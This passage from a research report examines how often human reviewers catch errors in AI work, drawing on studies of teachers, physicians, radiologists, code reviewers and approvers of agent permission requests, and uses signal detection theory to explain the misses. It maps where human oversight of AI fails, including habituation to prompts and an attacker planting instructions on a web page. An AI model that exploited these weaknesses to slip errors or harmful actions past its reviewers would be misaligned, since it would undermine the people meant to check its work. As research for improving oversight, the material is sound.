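*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested reviewers who knew their subject better. EduPanel is a system of three LLM agents that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten of these qualities by themselves. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of EduPanel's scores with planted errors of at least two points. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

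Counting an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores. These rates are close to those of the imaginary reviewer who checked 1,000 decisions, so if few of EduPanel's scores were wrong, most of the experts' objections would also be mistaken.

Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, which replace the best possible score with the worst or the reverse. They were somewhat better at catching undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

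Experts revised their own scores 21% of the time when EduPanel's score was a planted error and 17% of the time when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without acting on it. That would be a serious failure if EduPanel's score took effect by default, as an agent's draft does when the user clicks "Send". In this experiment, however, the experts had already given their own scores, so an expert who spotted an error in EduPanel's score was right to keep their own. Although the experts objected to fewer than half of the planted errors, at most 21% of those errors can have changed a final score.

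EduPanel also caught mistakes that the experts had missed. It flagged an error in a video on cell division, which placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. On the scores without planted errors, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw EduPanel's assessment. The benefit is less certain than these figures suggest, because the researcher who set the reference scores had also read EduPanel's comments, and no group rescored the videos without AI.

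### Drafted messages to patients

Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine, because errors there can have serious consequences and the reviewers are highly trained. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists as a misspelt medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) dismissed as a stomach bug.

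PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested whether 20 physicians would catch the errors in four faulty AI-generated drafts. On average, they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have counted these reviews as careful. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use.

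In live use, clinicians can also ignore a draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use before sending them. A miss rate of two-thirds in a simulation therefore does not mean that two-thirds of faulty drafts reach patients. The physicians in the simulation had to work with every draft, and they may have been less watchful because most of the drafts were good.

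### Physicians who receive wrong advice

A reviewer can also reach an answer before seeing the LLM's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, first on their own. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, an LLM system that cites medical sources. They judged whether each cited source supported that answer and gave a final answer of their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

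That average combines four situations. The published counts make it possible to separate them.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 (99%) |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 (64%) |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 (65%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 (0%) |

Across the 92 decisions with wrong advice, physicians were right in 52% before seeing the advice and 34% afterwards. Chanda and colleagues emphasise that physicians resisted wrong advice in 65% of cases, but this figure covers only physicians who already had the right answer. No physician who started with a wrong answer and received wrong advice found the right one.

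When physicians judged that none of CORA's cited sources supported its wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they judged that at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The researchers did not vary the citations at random, so this does not prove that the citations caused physicians to change their answers. Physicians who already doubted their answers may have been readier to see support in the sources. But the physicians had checked the evidence, as a careful reviewer should, and most of those who found it convincing abandoned a correct answer.

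More explanation does not necessarily help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a misleading LLM answer often failed to improve or did worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are too imprecise to indicate more than the direction of these results.

Experienced reviewers catch more errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 20% of cases, moderately experienced ones in 25% and very experienced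 ones in 46%. When it was correct, all three groups were right about 80% of the time. The suggestions did not come from an LLM or any other working system, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice they attribute to AI.

### Dictated notes, where review removed most errors

Review can work much better than this. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 medical notes from two US health care organisations. A physician dictated each note, software transcribed it, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version with their own careful transcription of the recording. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's future care, as dropping the "no" from a finding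 could.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced clinically significant errors by 91%. The physicians then removed about half of the remainder, close to the catch rates in the experiments on web answers and teaching videos. This comparison is a little unfair to the physicians, because they received only the errors that a professional had missed.

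The transcriptionists had several advantages. Editing was their whole job, and they worked from the recording, so they did not have to judge whether a sentence sounded plausible. Errors were also frequent, at more than seven per 100 words, so they had a constant reason to pay attention. The physicians received nearly clean text. Some evidently did not read it, since 16 signed notes still contained the transcriptionist's mark for an inaudible word, which the physician was supposed to fill in. In three of these notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

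*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a difference. It does, but transcriptionists produced most of that fall, and in the workflow the paper describes, the draft goes straight to the clinician. The errors also differ, because an LLM that summarises a consultation mostly errs by leaving things out, and a reviewer can catch an omission only by remembering what is missing.

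### The catch rates compared

| Finished work | Reviewers | Sample | Type of error | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web answers with a summary (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study) | 12 technology employees | Up to 24 judgments per summary | The agent's own mistakes | 39%, 52% and 65% |
| Web answers with a trace (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study) | 12 technology employees | 24 judgments per display | The agent's own mistakes | 54% with both displays |
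| Scores for teaching videos (Dong and colleagues) | 12 people with teaching experience | 312 judgments of 26 errors | Planted scores, two to four points off | 44% |
| Replies to patients (Biro and colleagues) | 20 primary care physicians | 4 faulty drafts each | Wrong or missing medical advice | About 33% |
| Answers to dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 46 physicians | 92 decisions | The LLM's own wrong answers | 34% |
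| Mammogram ratings (Dratsch and colleagues) | 27 radiologists | 12 wrong suggestions each | Planted wrong categories | 20% to 46%, rising with experience |
| Dictated notes (Zhou and colleagues) | Professional transcriptionists | 468 errors in 217 notes | Speech recognition errors | 91% |
| Dictated notes (Zhou and colleagues) | The physicians who dictated them | 41 remaining errors | Errors left after the transcriptionist | 49% |

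The standard for catching an error differs between rows. The experts in the EduPanel study only had to disagree with a wrong score, whereas the dermatology physicians and the radiologists had to reach the right answer, which is harder. The figures for dictated notes are net reductions, so they include any new errors that the reviewers introduced. The order of the rates is therefore less informative than the gap between the transcriptionists and everyone else.

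The physicians did not catch a higher share of errors than the technology employees, though the physicians faced harder questions and a stricter standard. The technology employees also had two advantages that a physician with a full inbox lacks: they knew that their only task was to decide whether each answer was right, and at least half of the answers were wrong.

### Code that reviewers accept

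Software companies review far more AI work than any of these experiments covered, but their records don't show what share of errors reviewers catch. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output with AI. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the shared code. By April 2026, ten months after the request, active developers were producing 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025.

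The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. If reverts were a good measure of errors that got past review, this would mean the company had doubled its output and cut human review without lowering quality.

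However, a developer reverts a change only after noticing a fault, tracing it to that change and deciding to undo the change instead of patching it. Suppose 4 in every 100 changes are faulty and developers revert half of those. If faulty changes double to 8 and developers revert only a quarter of them, the revert rate stays at 2%, but the faulty changes left in the code rise from 2 to 6 in every 100. Weaker review could produce this pattern, because people who have not read the code are less likely to recognise where a fault came from.

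Bug fixes can be separate evidence of errors that reviewers missed. Pull requests that fixed bugs rose 2.6-fold per developer, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests in general, but the researchers could not tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. They also found that in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to fix a bug in the same repository than to add a feature. That is mildly reassuring, but the data did not show whether a fix changed the same files as the AI-written code.

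They also found that pull requests with the company's "created by AI" label were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are changes that undo other changes. This result does not measure how often developers had to undo changes written by AI.

He and colleagues interpret their findings as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that reverts miss defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. The data don't support a stronger conclusion, because reverts reveal only some of the errors that escaped review.

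Human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with it. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with AI use and 46% for the others. In open-source projects, most pull requests that people write with AI close without an explicit review, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026).

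### People and AI together

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI systems working together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination can still do better than the person alone. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite the meta-analysis less precisely, as showing that the combination does worse on average than either alone.

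The dermatology experiment fits this description. The physicians were right in 70.8% of decisions alone and 82.6% with CORA. But CORA's own answers were right in 87.5% (644 of 736), so the physicians would have done better by accepting all of them. With CORA, they were right in 31 of the 92 decisions it got wrong, a catch rate of 34%, and wrong in 67 of the 644 it got right, or 10%. The 10% amounted to more decisions than the 34% because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong.

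## Why do attentive people miss errors?

An attentive reviewer may miss an error because it looks just like correct work, or because it looks slightly suspicious but not enough to justify an objection. The catch rate doesn't distinguish between these two causes. The physicians who accepted wrong answers about dermatology may have noticed nothing, or they may have had a doubt and dismissed it. Signal detection theory, a mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty, separates the ability to recognise errors from the readiness to object.

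### Sensitivity and threshold

In the model, the reviewer's impression of each item is a number that is higher for more suspicious items. These numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for correct items and on *d′* ("d prime") for wrong items. The reviewer objects when the number exceeds a threshold, *t*.

The distance *d′* is the reviewer's sensitivity. If it is 0, wrong items look exactly like correct ones. If it is 1.5, a wrong item looks more suspicious than a correct one about 86% of the time, but the two groups' suspicion levels still overlap, so any threshold produces some misses and some false alarms. Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. To catch more errors without more false alarms, the reviewer needs higher sensitivity.

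The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. If *p* is the share of wrong items, the total cost of mistakes is lowest at

*t* = *d′*/2 + ln(*β*)/*d′*, where *β* = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

The catch rate is then Φ(*d′* − *t*) and the false alarm rate is Φ(−*t*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve below *z*. The table applies these formulas to a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.5.

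| Share of items that are wrong | Cost of a miss | Best threshold | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| 5% | Same as a false alarm | 2.71 | 11% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 19 times a false alarm | 0.75 | 77% | 23% |

In the second row, correct items outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so *β* is 19 and the threshold rises by ln(19)/1.5, or 1.96. The reviewer is just as able and attentive as before but catches about one error in nine. In the third row, the heavier penalty for a miss exactly offsets the rarity of errors.

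Suppose this reviewer checks 1,000 decisions, 50 of which are wrong. With the high threshold, they catch about 6 errors and raise about 3 false alarms. With the low threshold, they catch 39 errors but also question about 215 correct decisions. If missing an error is as bad as raising a false alarm, the high threshold is much better. But approving everything unread would produce 50 mistakes, only two or three more than the high threshold does.

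### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues first measured this in 2005. When a target appeared in 1% of searches instead of 50%, people missed it 30% of the time instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have since found the same pattern in airport screeners and in drivers watching for hazards.

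A higher threshold for flagging errors explains only part of why attentive people miss them. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that as targets became rarer, people's sensitivity stayed the same, but they needed more evidence before calling an item a target and gave up searching sooner. In a long report, a reviewer who stops early may never reach the sentence that contains the error.

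The best field evidence comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 old cases into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Half showed cancer, but they arrived so slowly that cancer remained rare, at about 1% of all cases. One of 14 radiologists read each case. Six of the 14 later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where they knew they were in a study.

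| | In normal work (about 1% cancer) | In the laboratory (50% cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists could see many of the cancers they missed in normal work. Seven of those 15 cancers were found by all six laboratory readers, and the other eight were each found by at least one.

These figures imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in normal work. If the radiologists had changed only their threshold, reducing false alarms from 27% to 20%, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers, not 30%. It is uncertain how much of the increase in misses came from a higher threshold and how much from lower sensitivity, because the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant and the two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer.

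Lapses of attention would fit the figures equally well. If the radiologists had kept their laboratory threshold and sensitivity but called one case in five healthy without taking it in, they would have missed 30% of the cancers and flagged 22% of the healthy cases. Their actual rates were almost exactly these, though that doesn't prove lapses were the cause.

A recent experiment makes lapses of attention a more plausible explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else.

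When the target was present, people whose targets were rare reported more mind wandering, and mind wandering went with more misses. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, target frequency often added little to their predictions. They still conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect, because the statistical models performed similarly and two decades of earlier research suggest it does. Participants judged their own attention, and frequent questions about it may have kept them more focused than usual. The link between mind wandering and misses suggests that some of the "attentive" people in earlier experiments may not have been attentive throughout.

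Rare kinds of errors are also easier to miss. In an experiment by Mitroff and Biggs, players of a game looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who often corrects an agent's dates may likewise catch wrong dates but miss an unusual error, such as a wrongly cancelled appointment.

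Whether rarity makes people more reluctant to object can depend on feedback. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. Blue dots made up half of the first 200 and a tenth of the next 400. Participants became stricter about what counted as blue when they were told after every answer whether they were right, and more lenient when they got no feedback. Their sensitivity was largely unchanged in both conditions.

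Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they rarely answer "yes" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious about answering "yes". Reviewers of automated work usually get lopsided feedback. They soon discover a mistaken objection because it stalls the work for no reason, but they may never learn of an error they missed. This should make them approve more, although Lyu and colleagues did not test this kind of feedback.

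### Is it reasonable to miss rare errors?

Evans and colleagues call the response to rarity "probably adaptive" in most circumstances, since someone who sees a strange light in the sky is right to doubt that it is a flying saucer. Likewise, in the second row of the first table, a reviewer who objected more often would make more mistakes overall.

This argument holds when a miss does about as much harm as a false alarm, as it might for a comma in an internal memo, but not when a miss does far more. Suppose that one in 1,000 of an agent's requests is harmful and that wrongly refusing a harmless one wastes 30 seconds. The reviewer from the example should still use the threshold that catches 77% if a miss wastes 999 times as much time, or a little over eight hours of work. Deleting a project folder that has no backup could easily waste more than that.

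The radiologists treated a missed cancer as worse than an unnecessary follow-up. If they had treated the two as equally bad, the best threshold at 1% prevalence would have caught fewer than 5% of the cancers, but they caught 70%. The laboratory session suggests that they could have caught more, though whether they should have remains a question.

People also cannot adjust their thresholds as freely as the formula assumes. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe argues that it is not enough to remind oneself that a rare target is important, because people have little voluntary control over how they search. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* partly supports this. Making rare targets more rewarding to find improved performance, but rarity still had a stronger effect than reward.

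Two further conditions often fail in practice. The reviewer has to know roughly how common errors are, but that share can change when a company updates its model or an attacker plants instructions on a web page. The person who sets the threshold also has to bear the consequences of both false alarms and missed errors. A developer with a deadline loses time to every false alarm, but customers may suffer most of the harm from a missed error. Approving quickly can then be reasonable for the developer but harmful to everyone else.

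### Relying on an automated aid

Automation can make errors rare by handling the common ones. In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flight task. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required a button press. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told them the aid was not completely reliable but the gauges and map were always right.

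The aid gave no alert for six of the events. Students with the aid missed 41% of these six, while students without it missed only 3%. Psychologists call this an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. Students without the aid had to find all 100 events themselves, while those with it had to find only six. The aid therefore turned an ordinary watching task into a search for rare targets.

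The aid also gave six instructions that contradicted the gauges or the map. Students followed 65% of them, making errors of commission. The threshold formula does not explain this well, because the gauges were always right and anyone who read them had no uncertain evidence to weigh. The students either did not look, or looked and trusted the aid too much.

Relying on the aid was reasonable in one respect, because it was usually right. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. But they were not significantly better at following the moving target with the joystick, so the aid does not seem to have freed much attention for that task. Students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility also made more errors of both kinds, which suggests they felt less need to check.

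Pilots made similar errors when the simulated stakes were higher. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. Before the flights, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Almost all of them shut down an engine anyway. Afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the rule and agreed with it, so neither ignorance nor a deliberate choice to trust the alert explains their error.

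Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, attributes complacency to divided attention. It occurs when people handle several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention, and it affects experts as well as beginners. On this account, operators become complacent because they take attention from the task that seems to need it least, not because they are lazy. Someone who supervises an agent while answering email is in the same position.

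Such errors can look alike but have different causes. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that calling them "over-reliance" encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all of these causes. Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students, gives this some support. Teaching students about both kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six but had no effect on errors of omission. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction from the aid did not reduce either kind.

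### Better systems and lower effort

People may also put in less effort because a system is good. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, presents a formal model in which people have less reason to stay attentive as the AI improves. A better AI can then lead to worse final results. Suppose one AI is wrong on 25% of cases and its user catches 60% of the errors, so 10% of the final answers are wrong. A better AI is wrong on only 15% of cases, but if its user is less attentive and catches 20% of the errors, 12% of the final answers are wrong.

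Dell'Acqua tested the model by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. Collins (2024) explains in *Human-AI collaboration* that the recruiters had to judge the applicants' mathematical ability, using data from an international test of adult skills. According to Big Think, recruiters with the higher-quality AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations more blindly and performed worse than those with the lower-quality AI.

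Lower effort probably reduces sensitivity, since a reviewer who looks more briefly gathers less evidence. Changing the threshold cannot restore it. If sensitivity falls from 1.5 to 0.75, a reviewer using the best threshold goes from catching 77% of errors with 23% false alarms to catching 65% with 35% false alarms.

Collins asks in his subtitle whether the result might be better when the human is asleep at the wheel. An employer would need to know how well the AI performs alone. In the dermatology experiment, physicians would have been right more often if they had accepted every answer from the LLM, so putting more effort into forming their own view did not always help. However, a reviewer who doesn't improve average accuracy can still be worth employing if their job is to stop rare, serious errors and they catch them.

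### Repeated warnings

Habituation is a declining response to something that appears repeatedly. It often accompanies the rare-error effect, because most warnings are harmless, but it comes from familiarity with the prompt rather than from the rarity of errors. A person could therefore become habituated to a prompt even if many of the requests behind it were harmful.

Research on security prompts found both inattention and habit among users long before LLM agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite Felt and colleagues (2012), who found that few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. They also cite Böhme and Köpsell (2010), who found that people accept consent dialogs by rule of thumb when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. Warnings can still work despite habituation, but Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that their effectiveness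 depends strongly on their design.

The threshold formula assumes that the reviewer has looked at the item. A person who reads half of the prompts and approves the rest halves both their catch rate and their false alarm rate. The reviewer with a 77% catch rate and a 23% false alarm rate would then appear to have rates of 39% and 11%. An experimenter who saw only those two numbers would calculate a sensitivity of about 0.9 and a higher threshold. But the problem would be that the person skipped half of the prompts, and neither more knowledge nor a greater willingness to object would fix that.

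### Consequences that the reviewer cannot see

A reviewer can read the whole request and still miss an error because the request does not contain the evidence of it. Boeing 757 pilots in Olson and Sarter's study faced this difficulty, among others, and were especially likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

Hossain and colleagues' experiment with agent requests helps to separate this cause from rarity. Half of the requests were harmful, so participants had no reason to regard harmful ones as unusual, and each person judged only 12 requests, which left little time for habituation. With the plain prompt, they nevertheless approved 55% of the harmful requests. The published counts imply that sensitivity rose with each addition to the prompt:

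- 1.3 with the plain prompt
- 1.4 with the exact details
- 1.6 with the full log
- 1.8 with the stated consequence

Participants who saw the consequence also needed less evidence to refuse. At their 14% false alarm rate, this change alone would have raised the catch rate from 45% with the plain prompt to only about 57%. The actual rate was 76%. By this rough calculation, better evidence accounts for more of the improvement than greater readiness to refuse does.

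### Thresholds with LLM output

Data from other 2026 experiments allow the same calculation for finished LLM work. The last column of the table below is for a reviewer with the same sensitivity who uses the best threshold when missed errors and false alarms are equally bad.

| Review task | Share of items that were wrong | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Catch rate at the best threshold |
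|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent requests, plain prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 74% |
| Agent requests, stated consequence | 50% | 76% | 14% | 1.8 | 81% |
| Web answers, ordinary trace | 50% | 54% | 8% | 1.5 | 77% |
| AI scores for teaching videos | About 22% | 44% | 10% | 1.1 | 28% |

The people who checked web answers had almost the same sensitivity as the reviewer in the worked example, but they caught 54% of the errors instead of 77% because they accepted answers too readily for a task in which half were wrong. The teachers faced fewer errors and caught more of them than the formula recommends when misses and false alarms are equally bad.

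The false alarm rates are similar in all four rows, so reviewers may bring a fairly fixed threshold for objecting to AI work and adjust it only slightly to the errors in front of them, perhaps because they are used to output that is mostly right. But the samples are small, the calculation treats each group as one average reviewer, and the tasks differed in difficulty and in what counted as an objection. A direct test would show reviewers the same LLM errors at different frequencies, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms.

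## Which kinds of active involvement raise the catch rate?

Giving a reviewer more work tends to raise the catch rate when the work leads them to evidence that could show the decision is wrong, but it can lower the rate when it only makes objecting harder. Researchers have mostly tested one kind of involvement at a time, on different tasks, so comparisons between the kinds are rough.

Reviewers may catch more errors only because they object more readily, so how often they reject correct items matters as much as how many errors they catch.

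### Having to supply the right answer

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) compared asking reviewers only to mark a value as wrong with asking them to also enter the right one, in an experiment with 2,784 online workers in the United States.

Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A statement above each table gave one value "according to the AI", such as a company's emissions in a certain category in 2020, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and knew the correct values from earlier work by experts. The first three tables were for a separate test, so the results cover the other seven, four of which had a wrong value in the statement.

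Participants who had to enter the right value objected less often. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, or about one extra correct judgement for every seven people. In a regression that adjusted for their background, attitudes and time spent, accuracy was the same in both groups. The abstract warns that the requirement reduced engagement and led people to accept more wrong suggestions, but it did not make their judgements worse overall.

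The requirement seems to have made reviewers less willing to object. If the catch rate fell by 3 points in this test, the false alarm rate would have to fall by almost 9 points for accuracy to rise by two. If 50 of 1,000 decisions were wrong, changes of that size would let through one or two more errors and prevent about 80 mistaken objections. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does.

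Beck and colleagues attribute the drop in objections to people avoiding extra work. Some people may also have looked for a better value, found none and withdrawn a mistaken objection. Both would reduce false alarms, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

The kind of error affected the catch rate much more than the requirement did. Participants caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell of the table, but 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. Having to enter a number does not teach anyone those rules. For one correct value that took similar knowledge to judge, only 21% of judgements were right.

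Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Beck and colleagues measured the attitudes of 1,230 of the participants a week before the test, and those with less favourable views of AI were more accurate, although they also raised more false alarms. More than half of the values in the test were wrong, so people who objected readily had an advantage. In work where 5% of decisions are wrong, objecting as readily could lower accuracy. The result is also a correlation, so it does not show that making people more sceptical would make them better reviewers.

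### Deciding first, waiting or asking for advice

Doctors sometimes use checklists and deliberate pauses to push themselves to think before acting on a first impression. Such measures are called cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with AI advice.

Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong in a quarter of cases because it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrate. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation straight away. With the forcing designs, they had to do one of the following:

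- choose an answer before seeing the advice, with the option to change it afterwards
- wait 30 seconds for the advice to appear
- click a button if they wanted to see the advice

The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove. The third row is calculated from the published averages.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
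| Chose the right ingredient when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the advice was right | About 40% | About 72% | About 67% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 36% to 52%. Only about half of those who rejected it under these designs then chose the right ingredient. People who had no AI did better on the questions where the advice was wrong than either group with advice.

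Forcing did not reliably change overall accuracy, because people also seem to have used correct advice less. By a rough calculation, their accuracy rose 19 points when the AI was wrong and fell about 5 points when it was right. These effects would cancel out if the AI were wrong about one time in five. With a more reliable AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy, though it could still be worthwhile if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

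Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer having people decide first over making them wait 30 seconds, although it may have been too small to detect a difference.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 when the advice appeared immediately). They also liked them slightly less, but that difference was not statistically significant. A clearer pattern was that people who liked and trusted a design less tended to do better when its advice was wrong. A company that chose its confirmation step by user satisfaction might therefore discard a more effective one.

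Forcing may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys demanding thought. A fully correct answer identified both the ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove (21 and 17 points), so the difference appeared mainly in choosing the replacement, the harder part of the task.

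Later research does not consistently favour forcing. *Who Does What?* (2026), which examines the roles people give LLMs in decisions, notes that some studies found cognitive forcing can make automation bias worse. It also describes forcing functions meant to protect people from LLM hallucinations (plausible but false statements). These functions have users read the material first, highlight parts of it or form their own view.

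### Working on an agent's plan

Editing a plan looks like a strong form of involvement, because the user can correct a mistake before the agent acts on it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether editing helps people judge plans and complete tasks. In the study, 248 people used a simulated assistant based on GPT-3.5, an older model, for six everyday tasks such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. Three of the assistant's plans were correct and three were flawed.

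The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group could edit the plan, one could approve or change each action as the assistant carried out the plan, one could do both, and one could do neither. The researchers measured how often each person trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one.

| | Neither | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the plan well placed | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
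| Tasks completed correctly | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarm setting (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan, agent often chose badly) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

A person who trusted every plan without reading it would have scored 50% on the first measure if nobody had edited the plans. Participants' trust was well placed in 75% to 97% of cases for correct plans, but only 3% to 27% for flawed ones. Still, 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one.

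Many of the edits made the plans worse. The three correct plans' scores fell from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. Only one of the flawed plans improved, from 2.0 to about 2.4. In the alarm task, the worsened plan also led to significantly fewer correct results.

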